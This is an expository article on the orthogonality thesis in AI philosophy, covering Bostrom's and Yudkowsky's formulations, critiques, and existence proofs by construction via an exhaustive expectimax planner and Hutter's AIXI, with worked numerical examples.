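# Idealized optimal agents with arbitrary utility functions as existence proofs for the orthogonality thesis

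## The orthogonality thesis and proof by construction

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. If the thesis is true, a machine that counts grains of sand could be as capable as one that works to cure diseases, and its goal would not be a sign of faulty reasoning. The thesis matters mainly as a premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. People who make these arguments use it to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what is worth doing.

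Some defenders argue for the thesis by construction. They define an agent, usually one with impossible amounts of computing power, but leave its goal unspecified, and they point out that it performs superbly whatever goal it is given. Whether this settles anything depends on which of the several claims called "the orthogonality thesis" they are defending.

### Bostrom's claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave it its usual wording, that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". If intelligence is plotted on one axis of a graph and motivation on the other, nearly every point represents a logically possible agent. Bostrom's examples of goals include calculating the decimal places of pi forever and maximizing the number of paperclips that will ever exist.

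He uses "intelligence" to mean something close to instrumental rationality: skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Philosophers dispute whether that is the right notion. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual case for AI risk needs a different notion of intelligence for its other premise.

The "more or less" in the thesis covers a few exceptions that Bostrom lists. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

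In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom limits the claim further. He writes that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligent part. He expects an AI with a simple goal like counting sand to be easier to create than one with human-like values. So evidence that some goals are much harder to instil than others does not count against the thesis as he states it.

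### The weak form, the strong form and what they deny

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, was defending something close to the orthogonality thesis before Bostrom named it. His *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory site Arbital, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. Both concern tractable goals, meaning goals that a capable mind could work out how to achieve. Making paperclips is tractable, but making a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible is not, because nobody could work out how to do it.

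The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that for each tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky tests this by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning to make paperclips on those terms, and they would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. If the strong form is right, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can plan at least as well as these people. The strong form would be false if the agent could keep its goal only through a mental defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it worse at planning.

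Arbital groups the opposing views as "inevitabilist" because they hold that intelligence leads to some particular goal. In one version, every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival. In another, an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on that goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life.

Some thinkers dispute the thesis or a version of it. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), which defends the thesis, cites András Kornai, who took up Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or contradict itself. In a remark that opens *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of the thesis because he thinks accepting it means giving up on education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence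 necessarily moral?* (2024) considers and rejects two kinds of reason for thinking superintelligence must be moral, namely that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other, or that there are moral facts that motivate whoever grasps them.

### The order of the quantifiers

Much of the confusion about the thesis comes from the words "every" and "some". Let *G* stand for a goal and *A* for an agent. Three claims are easy to run together:

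- For every *G* there is some capable *A* that has *G*.
- Every design for *A* accepts every *G*.
- Among capable agents, every *G* is equally likely.

Arbital defines the orthogonality thesis only as the claim that, across the whole space of designs, "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal. The entry includes an example of a design that cannot accept every goal, a computable relative of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized reward-maximizing agent. This design can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, so nobody could easily adapt it to want large diamonds in the outside world. The example is consistent with the thesis as long as some other design can want diamonds.

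The claim about likelihood is separate, but people easily confuse the two because many hear "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". In an informal poll in the essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose a reading on which it concerns only what is possible. Those samples are tiny, but the answers changed with the wording, which is some evidence that the wording misleads. Jessica Taylor, another critic, traces the problem to Bostrom's phrase "could in principle", since an agent may exist in the mathematical sense for every pairing of intelligence and goals while some pairings are far more natural than others.

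The order of the quantifiers also determines how each claim can be refuted. An inevitabilist holds that there is one goal that every capable agent has, so a single capable agent without that goal would refute the claim. Proving the orthogonality thesis is harder because it requires a capable agent for each tractable goal. A single tractable goal that no capable agent could have would refute the thesis, so someone can reject it without being an inevitabilist.

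*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest version that falls between the two, on which high capability does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. Two capable agents with no final goal in common would be enough to establish this. Many practical warnings about AI require no stronger version of the thesis.

The thesis also depends on a quantifier over environments, which usually goes unstated. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) ask whether a given pairing of intelligence and goal must be possible in any environment or only in some. They call these strong and weak orthogonality, but the distinction is not the one Yudkowsky draws. Their counterexamples work only against the strong version. An agent among powerful rivals may do better by visibly rewriting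 its goals so that others will trust its promises, and the smarter it is, the more it may rewrite. They accept the thesis in full for an agent with no rivals, since it has no such reason to change its goals.

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reads the thesis as a general separation of intelligence from values and replies that it does not apply to large language models, which absorb human values and knowledge from the same text. That may well be true of language models, but it would not refute a claim that some other design keeps the two apart. Heylighen also argues more broadly that an intelligence separated from its values would face a combinatorial explosion of options that no physical computer could search. If that is right, it threatens the thesis for real machines, though not for idealized ones with unlimited computing power.

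### Counting minds and exhibiting one

The older argument that an agent exists for every goal appeals to the number of possible minds. A million bits can describe 2^1,000,000 different minds. As Arbital points out, each of them is another chance for the claim that some mind has a property *P* to be true, and another chance for the claim that no mind has *P* to be false. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2008 with a trillion bits, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, and the short entry *Mind design space is wide* has a version with a billion yes-or-no design choices. The exponent ranges from a million to a trillion across these versions without making the argument stronger or weaker, which suggests that the argument depends little on the number.

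Anton Geraschenko (2016), commenting on the Arbital entry, explained why. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorization (12 is 2 × 2 × 3), and the fact that there are infinitely many whole numbers doesn't mean that one of them must have a second. The size of a space makes it more likely that something in it has a given property only if nothing rules that property out. The 2008 essay partly concedes this by claiming that a mind exists with almost any "logically consistent" property, since whether great intelligence is consistent with an arbitrary goal is the question in dispute.

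Some preferences are circular, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Geraschenko argued that the vastness of mind space supports the possibility of arbitrarily powerful minds with such preferences as well as it supports the possibility of paperclip maximizers. But the defenders of the thesis he had spoken to did not count circular preferences as goals, and he suspected that more exclusions would follow as people understood intelligence better. If "goal" just means whatever a powerful agent can have, the thesis becomes a tautology.

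Yudkowsky granted much of this. In his replies to Geraschenko, he allowed that the argument from size may be too crude to be more than an aid to intuition, useful against people who ask what "AIs" will want as though AIs were a foreign tribe. But he ranks it lowest of six arguments, and he answered that the higher-ranked ones do not support circular preferences equally well. In the Arbital entry, a sceptic similarly asks whether the arguments would also show that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from size supports a brilliant mind that wants paperclips no better than it supports this one. But one can write down explicit designs for effective agents that take any utility function as an input, and there is no obvious design for an otherwise effective agent that takes any answer to 2 + 2 as an input. This seems a sound reply to the factorization objection, because someone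 who gives an example no longer relies on the size of the space it came from.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an intermediate argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that for any mind that could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes in return for a large enough payment, there is another mind in which the same calculations steer the actions directly. This improves on counting because it starts from a kind of planner that certainly exists and describes how to change it. But it still assumes that the part of a mind that works out how to make cubes can be cleanly separated from the part that decides whether to make them, whereas a reader can check where the goal enters an explicit formula.

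### Utility functions, policies and histories

These constructions use the vocabulary of decision theory, which can be illustrated by a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Each morning she sees a dark or clear sky. This is a percept, a single input to the agent. She then takes or leaves the umbrella, which is her action, and receives a second percept, rain or dry weather. The whole sequence (for example, dark sky, leave umbrella, rain) is a history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history so far. She decides once, choosing between two actions after one of two percepts, so she has four possible policies.

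A utility function gives each complete history a number, with higher numbers preferred. Suppose hers assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to carrying the umbrella in any weather and 0 to a soaking. The expected utility of a policy π is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its history *h* under that policy:

EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) · U(*h*), summed over all histories *h*.

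In this example, the sky is dark on 40% of mornings. Rain follows a dark sky 75% of the time and a clear sky 10% of the time. A second commuter has the same beliefs about the weather and a utility function that assigns 10 to getting soaked and 0 to everything else.

| Policy | Expected utility, prefers to stay dry | Expected utility, prefers a soaking |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 8.0 | 0 |
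| Never take it | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Take it only under a dark sky | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Take it only under a clear sky | 5.8 | 3.0 |

An expected utility maximizer picks the policy with the highest figure in its column. The first commuter takes the umbrella under dark skies, and the second never takes it. Both use the same probabilities and arithmetic, and the second reasons no worse than the first. Armstrong says the thesis would be trivially true for an AI built this way, because a programmer could swap one utility function for another. He adds that many agents, including humans and neural networks, do not work this way.

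### What a construction has to show

The umbrella table already leaves the goal open, but it proves almost nothing about intelligence. A construction must meet several conditions to count as a proof.

A proof by construction has to define an agent for each goal it claims to cover. If there are finitely many policies, there is always a best one. With infinite histories, the sum of utilities may have no finite value, or every policy may have a better one, and then the formula doesn't define an agent. The proof must therefore state which utility functions it allows, and it covers only those. Some goals have to be excluded in any case. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that the agent would need five planets' worth of material to write them down.

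The goal also has to drive the agent's behaviour. An observer can describe any object as a maximizer by inventing a utility function that assigns 1 to the history the object produces and 0 to all others. Armstrong therefore distinguishes a utility function programmed into an agent from one that merely summarizes what the agent does, and only the first shows that the agent has the goal.

The commuters choose perfectly, but they already know the odds of rain, and most of what people call intelligence lies in finding such things out. To show that an agent is capable, a convincing construction needs a theorem that the agent does well across many environments, by a standard that does not favour one goal over another.

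Finally, anyone offering a proof by construction must say what "exist" means. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2015) asked whether the thesis allows an arbitrarily dumb search with arbitrarily large computing power, or whether it also requires efficiency. Yudkowsky answered that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and roughly its equal in technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap approaches zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thought the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, but he called even that "a bit dicey" and pointed out that it has no bearing on efficiency. Geraschenko similarly objected that such agents make the thesis true only by widening the space of minds beyond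 the ones anybody needs to worry about. A formula with unlimited computing power can therefore support the weak form, if "possible" means mathematically possible. The strong form is about how hard it is to pursue a goal, and an agent with unlimited computing power is poor evidence about that.

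## Exhaustive search over plans for any utility function

The simplest construction is an agent that already knows how its world works and has unlimited time to think. Its world has finitely many actions and percepts and ends after a fixed number of steps, so the possible histories form a finite tree. The agent follows every branch to its end, scores each ending with its utility function and finds the action with the highest expected utility. This approach derives from backward induction, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. Computer scientists call the version below expectimax.

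### How the procedure works

Each leaf of the tree is a complete history, and the utility function *u* assigns each leaf a number. The agent works back from the leaves. Where a percept comes next, the agent averages the values of the possible percepts, weighting each by its probability. Where an action comes next, it takes the maximum value over its possible actions. In the pseudocode, P(x | h, a) is the probability of percept x after history h and action a.

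```
function value(h, u):
    if h is complete:
        return u(h)
    return the maximum over actions a of score(h, a, u)

function score(h, a, u):
    return the sum over percepts x of
        P(x | h, a) * value(h + a + x, u)

function act(h, u):
    return an action a that maximizes score(h, a, u)
```

Calling `act` at every incomplete history gives a policy. The goal *u* is an argument of the function, so the same code runs with any *u* the programmer passes.

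The averages and maxima have to alternate in the order of events, because the agent makes its later choices after seeing some percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the recursion as a single expression of alternating maxima and sums. His agent adds up rewards, which is one possible choice of *u*. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) leaves the choice open. It defines an agent by its beliefs about the environment, a utility function on histories, a discount on later utilities, and its sets of possible actions and observations.

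### Why no other policy does better

For any policy π, let V^π(h) be the expected utility of following π from history h onwards, and let V(h) be the number that `value` returns. We claim that V^π(h) ≤ V(h) for every h, with equality for the policy π* that `act` produces.

If h is complete, both numbers are u(h). Now suppose the claim holds for every history with k steps left, and let h have k + 1 steps left. If π takes action a at h, then

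V^π(h) = Σ P(x | h, a) · V^π(hax) ≤ Σ P(x | h, a) · V(hax) ≤ V(h), summing over percepts x.

Replacing V^π with V cannot decrease the sum, because the induction hypothesis applies to each history hax, which has k steps left, and probabilities are never negative. The new sum is at most V(h), because V(h) is the largest such sum over all actions. For π*, both steps are equalities. By induction, the claim holds at the start of the tree, so no policy has a higher expected utility than π*. Choosing actions at random does not help, since an average of scores cannot exceed the largest score.

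The proof needs finiteness so that the maximum exists and the sums are finite, and Hutter makes similar assumptions. Apart from that, *u* can be any real-valued function on complete histories.

*On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) gives a machine-checked proof of a more general result. Its framework lets the user choose how to combine uncertain outcomes, for example by taking the worst case instead of the average. The paper identifies conditions under which backward induction still returns a best policy, which ordinary averaging meets but some other ways of combining outcomes do not. The agents in this framework collect a reward at each step, but an arbitrary *u* fits if the state records the whole history and the only reward is *u*, given at the end. Backward induction therefore works for any *u*, as long as the way of combining outcomes meets the conditions.

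### Clips, staples and coins

Suppose an agent has one coin and makes two moves. First, it can spend the coin on wire, which arrives with probability 0.8, or keep the coin. It then sees whether it has wire and makes either clips or staples. It gets 10 clips or 20 staples if it has wire, and 1 clip or 2 staples from scrap if it doesn't.

Suppose *u* counts clips. The agent works backwards from the second move, where it will make clips whatever has happened, getting 10 if it has wire and 1 if it does not. Buying is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and keeping the coin is worth 1, so the agent buys. If *u* counts staples, buying is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4 and keeping the coin is worth 2, so it buys again. If *u* counts coins, the agent keeps its coin and is indifferent about what it makes afterwards.

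| First action | *u* counts clips | *u* counts staples | *u* counts coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy wire | 8.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Keep the coin | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only *u* differs between the columns. The three agents run the same code and have the same beliefs about the wire. The clip-maker and the staple-maker also make the same first move, so an observer who saw only that move could not tell them apart.

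Because *u* applies to whole histories, the goal need not be a product. A fourth agent might assign 1 to every history in which it pays for wire and gets none, and 0 to the rest. Buying is then worth 0.2, the probability that no wire arrives, and keeping the coin is worth 0, so the agent buys, which is the optimal choice even though the goal is ridiculous.

The pseudocode evaluates *u* only at the leaves, and no step checks whether *u* is worth maximizing. Someone who believes that good planning leads to a particular goal would have to point to the line where the goal changes. Arbital describes a paperclip maximizer as an agent built entirely out of questions of fact, such as how many paperclips would result from a given action. On this view, the agent doesn't disagree with people about what is valuable, because it never computes what is valuable.

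Telling the agent about morality would not help either. Its model of the world could include a neighbour who argues persuasively that staples are pointless. The agent would predict every word of the argument and any trouble the neighbour might cause. Those predictions would affect the probabilities in the tree but not the utilities at the leaves.

### The size of the tree

With 10 actions, 10 percepts and 20 steps, each step multiplies the number of branches by 100, and the tree has 100^20 = 10^40 leaves. A computer checking 10^18 leaves a second would need about 300 trillion years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Memory is less of a problem, since the agent can explore one branch at a time and keep only running totals.

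Even so, working backwards takes far less computation than comparing whole policies one by one, the method used for the four policies in the umbrella table. A policy for this world must specify an action for about 10^19 sequences of percepts, so the number of policies has roughly 10^19 digits.

Realistic worlds are much bigger. For an agent that receives video and responds with images, Hutter suggests about 2^65,536 combinations of action and percept per step and a lifetime of about 2^32 steps. The number of leaves would then have around 85 trillion digits.

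The tree has the same number of leaves for every *u*, but the search takes equal work only because the planner examines every branch. This equality does not by itself support the strong form of the thesis, on which an agent faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If *u* is a sum of rewards and the future depends only on the present situation, a planner can save work by merging branches that reach the same situation. With an arbitrary *u* on histories it often cannot, because *u* may depend on how the agent got there. Goals can therefore differ a great deal in how much work they save a bounded planner, even though these differences do not appear in exhaustive search.

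### What the agent is given

Chess offers a precedent for taking an unrunnable program seriously. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that a person was hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. As the entry *unbounded analysis* recounts, Claude Shannon described in 1950 how to play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Nobody could run this search, but it shows that Poe was wrong about what is possible in principle. It took another 47 years and new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning (skipping branches that cannot affect the choice), for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

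The exhaustive planner likewise refutes a claim about every possible planner, and it is just as uninformative about when anyone could build a practical one. The same entry also warns that a solution with unlimited computing may come too easily because it has removed whatever made the problem confusing. That worry is fair here, because people who expect intelligence to improve an agent's goals usually expect this to happen as the agent learns about the world or reflects on itself, and the exhaustive planner does neither. So it shows that planning well does not lead to any particular goal, but someone could still hold that learning or reflection does.

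The agent starts with a model of its world. Hutter says that, in the deterministic case, assuming a completely known environment has "trivialized everything". The proof takes all its probabilities from the model P, so the policy is only as good as P. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone plans correctly from the map and sets the pizza down in traffic. AIXI removes the assumption that the environment is known.

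The utility function is also given. Counting clips is easy in the example because the agent can see how many it has made. Someone who wanted a planner to promote human happiness would have to assign a number to every possible history of actions and percepts, and nobody knows how to do that well. Bostrom's version of the thesis allows for this difficulty.

The planner is also outside its world. It sends out actions and receives percepts, but nothing that happens in the tree can damage the computer or rewrite *u*. The planner cannot modify itself, and it is far larger than the world it models.

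Finally, the exhaustive planner is given unlimited computing power, which Levine calls a serious drawback of the classical picture. He compares that picture with active inference, a model from neuroscience in which the agent works with approximate beliefs and its goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. For example, if nearly all of a creature's distribution lies close to a body temperature of 37°C, being cold will surprise it, and it will put on a coat. A goal can therefore be specified without a utility function, and any bounded utility function over observations can be translated into such a distribution. But active inference also rewards the agent for the information it expects to gain, whatever its goal. Part of its motivation is therefore fixed by design, whereas the exhaustive planner seeks information only when that serves *u*.

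### Laplace's demon as an adviser

Armstrong also describes a variant without the toy world. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with arbitrarily large computing power and a decent understanding of physics, that computes the future course of events. He calls it a "Laplace demon" and adds that it can reason about probabilities. An obedient agent inside the universe has a measurable goal, and the demon advises it on how to reach that goal. Armstrong counts the pair as an "ultimate agent".

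The demon's advice is itself an event in the universe, so the demon has to work out what would follow from each piece of advice it might give, rather than compute a single future and report it. The planner does much the same for each action.

The variant adds a separation between the demon's knowledge and the client's goal. The demon's forecasts would be equally accurate for a client who wanted clips and for one who wanted coins. Anyone who thinks that only agents with good goals can plan superbly would have to explain why the forecasts would get worse when a client with a bad goal asks for them.

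Armstrong counts an agent as intelligent if it can achieve its goals effectively in general situations, whatever its inner workings. The demon and client together pass this test, even though the demon has no goal of its own and the client, which supplies the goal, need not be intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a unified mind will not accept this, but that objection applies less to the original planner, which does everything in one program. Armstrong concedes that the demon is impossible in practice.

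### Utility functions in the program and in the eye of the observer

Armstrong calls a utility function prescriptive if it is part of the agent's program and descriptive if it only summarizes the agent's preferences. The planner's *u* is prescriptive, so changing it changes what the agent does.

Descriptive utility functions are easy to find, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Similarly, an observer can invent a utility function that is maximized by a broken machine that always keeps the coin and makes staples, but inventing a different function would not change what the machine does.

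Armstrong relied on this fact in an earlier draft of his paper. He argued that any goal is equivalent to maximizing a utility function because an agent making finitely many decisions can always be seen as maximizing one. In the published version, he argues from measurable goals and reward signals instead. That seems an improvement, because the broken machine can also be seen as maximizing a utility function.

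A better sign of a goal, which Armstrong suggests in a footnote, is that the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this standard, a thermostat has only a fragile goal. Levine points out that if someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room instead of heating it. The exhaustive planner, given a correct model of the new wiring, would find a different policy that achieves the same goal.

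The goal is therefore part of the planning procedure, not of the policy it produces. Someone could run the planner once, store its choices in a table and delete *u*. In the same world the table would behave exactly as the planner does, but it could not adapt if the price of wire changed. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* allows for such agents because it treats the utility function as external to the agent. The function defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent need not represent it. Such a table may serve its designer's goal perfectly, but it is weaker evidence that the agent itself has a goal.

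Some descriptive utility functions do carry information. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Levine states, concerns preferences between lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. One axiom, transitivity, rules out the circular preferences among tea, coffee and water that Geraschenko raised. The others require that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals, and that mixing both lotteries with the same third one leaves the preference unchanged. The axioms restrict the pattern of preferences but not their content. Every *u* a programmer could give the planner produces preferences that satisfy all four.

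*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies this kind of description to large language models by fitting utilities to their stated preferences. It tests whether the utility of a lottery matches the average utility of its outcomes, and the match improved as the models grew larger. Nobody programmed these utilities in, so the result does not show that anyone could swap them for others. The utilities also became more alike as models became more capable, which is evidence about the minds that current training produces, not about which minds are possible.

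Inferring a goal from behaviour is also difficult because, as Levine notes, many combinations of a goal and a world model fit the same behaviour. An agent that keeps its coin may value coins, or it may value clips and wrongly believe that new wire will jam its machine. The exhaustive planner requires no such inference, since anyone can read *u* and P in its program.

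## AIXI, a universal agent for unknown environments

The exhaustive planner must be given a correct model of its world, however much computing power it has. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because the problem of driving is hard even to state precisely. His agent AIXI keeps the planner's search but replaces its model P with a weighted average of every computable hypothesis about the environment. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for that average.

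### The interaction loop

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle *k*, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In the simplest version, the agent lives for a fixed number of cycles and tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after all other moves, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would play badly.

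Without the reward, the agent and the environment would be formally alike, since each is a program that reads the other's output and writes its own. Hutter added the reward to break this symmetry. He expects the environment to include people, and he wants them to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round. He therefore decided at the outset that AIXI's task would come from outside the agent.

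### Solomonoff's prior

Before it has seen anything, the agent needs an initial probability for each hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign these in 1964. Each hypothesis is a program for a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Its weight is the probability of getting that program by tossing a fair coin to choose each bit. A program 3 bits long has weight 1/8, and one of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). No valid program is the beginning of another, so the total weight can't exceed 1.

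Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the universal prior to two older principles. Epicurus taught that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. The universal prior combines both by giving every program some weight and halving that weight for each extra bit of program length.

An agent can learn to predict its environment even if its prior gives the true program only a tiny weight. Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of bits, and an agent with this prior predicts them one at a time. Whenever the agent gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, seeing that bit eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program keeps its weight of 2^(−100), so this can happen at most 100 times. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions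 of Optimality*, state the general result that the number of wrong predictions is at most about the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that also read the agent's actions, and this weakens the guarantee. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to correctly predict the reward from its own actions, but it generally doesn't learn to predict what would have happened if it had taken other actions.

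### Hutter's equation

In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

```
a_k = argmax over a_k of  Σ over o_k r_k of
        ...
        max over a_m of   Σ over o_m r_m of
            [r_k + ... + r_m]  ×  Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q ranges over the programs with
    U(q, a_1 ... a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
```

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life. The other parts are easiest to read from the inside out:

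- *U* is the universal machine and *q* is a program for it. U(q, a_1 ... a_m) is the series of percepts that *q* outputs when it reads those actions.
- ℓ(q) is the length of *q* in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight under the universal prior.
- The sum over *q* adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly this series of percepts.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
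- The alternating maxima and sums are the tree search from the exhaustive planner. "Argmax" returns the best action instead of its value.

AIXI needs no separate learning step. By cycle *k*, the earlier actions and percepts are fixed, and a program that would have produced different percepts contributes nothing to the sum. For deterministic hypotheses, this elimination is all that Bayesian updating requires, since the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Dividing those weights by their total would turn them into probabilities, but the equation omits the division because it would scale every action's score by the same amount. Noisy environments need no special treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

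Given *U*, the lifetime and the sets of possible actions and percepts, the equation determines everything AIXI does except how it breaks ties. But no program can compute the equation exactly.

### Two levers

Suppose AIXI has only two hypotheses about a machine with two levers. The first is a 3-bit program in which the left lever drops a coin and the right lever does nothing. The second is a 5-bit program in which the levers are swapped. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. A coin gives a reward of 1, and no coin gives 0. The agent has two pulls.

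The first pull reveals which program is correct, so the second pull always earns 1. The first pull earns 0.8 on average if AIXI pulls left and 0.2 if it pulls right, so AIXI pulls left. If no coin drops, the 3-bit program's prediction was false, and the program is removed from the sum. The probability of the 5-bit program then rises from 0.2 to 1, so AIXI pulls right on the second pull.

If we reverse the reward, so that both programs output 1 when no coin drops and 0 when one does, the agent still thinks the left lever probably drops the coin, but this is now a reason to pull the right one.

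| First pull | Total expected reward if a coin brings 1 | Total expected reward if no coin brings 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Right | 1.2 | 1.8 |

To see how AIXI explores, suppose the machine has its original rewards and also a button that always brings a reward of 0.85. With one pull left, the button is the best choice. With two, pressing it twice brings 1.7, but pulling the left lever first brings 1.8 on average, because the agent then knows which lever to pull next. So AIXI gives up 0.05 now for information that is worth more later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) contrasts AIXI with agents that get a bonus for novelty. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and it stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

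### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

The proof that no policy beats the exhaustive planner also applies to AIXI, because replacing P with the mixture and *u* with the sum of rewards leaves the induction unchanged. AIXI therefore has the highest possible expected reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is optimal in precisely this sense, and that it does not get the highest reward in every individual environment.

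No agent can do well in every environment without knowing in advance which one it is in. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every cycle, or to hell, with a reward of 0 in every cycle. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. Whatever the agent does first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, and learning can't help because the mistake is permanent. In a milder example, only one of a great many actions ever brings a reward, and the agent has no information about which one. If the action is a six-digit code, any agent could fail 999,999 times before finding it.

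Specialized agents can also beat AIXI at tasks they already know. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car driven by such an agent, because it would start out knowing nothing about our world. This is true of an AIXI that has just been switched on, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a trained system only after receiving the same training data. Even then, they allow that a more specialized algorithm may do better on a particular set of tasks, though AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set became broader.

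Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even a policy that always pulls the left lever has this property, so Pareto optimality is not evidence of intelligence. They also showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend drastically on the choice of universal machine, which raises the question of how to define intelligence.

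Hutter proved a conditional result about learning. It concerns an agent like AIXI whose mixture covers only a chosen class of environments. If some policy can learn to do as well as possible in every environment in the class, this agent will too, and agents that do so are called self-optimizing. Such a policy exists for repeated games and classification tasks, for example, but not for heaven and hell.

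The averaged result is close to the neutral test of capability that an existence proof needs. The average covers every computable way of assigning rewards and every computable set of physical rules. It gives simple tasks more weight than complicated ones, but it gives benevolent and pointless tasks of the same complexity equal weight.

### Where the goal enters

The exhaustive planner accepts any utility function, whereas AIXI's equation always uses the sum of rewards r_k + ... + r_m. AIXI's tasks vary because the rewards it receives from the environment vary.

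To illustrate the difference, suppose two laboratories each have the two-lever machine, with the left lever dropping the coin in both. One laboratory gives a reward of 1 for a coin, and the other gives 1 for no coin. The agents are exact copies and nobody tells them the rule, so each now has four hypotheses. If programs with the reversed rule are two bits longer than the ones above, the lengths are 3 and 5 bits for the ordinary rule and 5 and 7 bits for the reversed one, and the probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

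| Lever that drops the coin | Rule | Probability | Lever that brings the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Coin brings 1 | 0.64 | Left |
| Right | Coin brings 1 | 0.16 | Right |
| Left | No coin brings 1 | 0.16 | Right |
| Right | No coin brings 1 | 0.04 | Left |

Both agents pull left first, because that brings a reward with probability 0.68. Both see a coin drop, but one receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. From then on, the first keeps pulling the left lever and the second pulls the right. The agents run the same code and started with the same beliefs, so they differ only in what they have learned about their laboratories, although an observer would say that one collects coins and the other avoids them.

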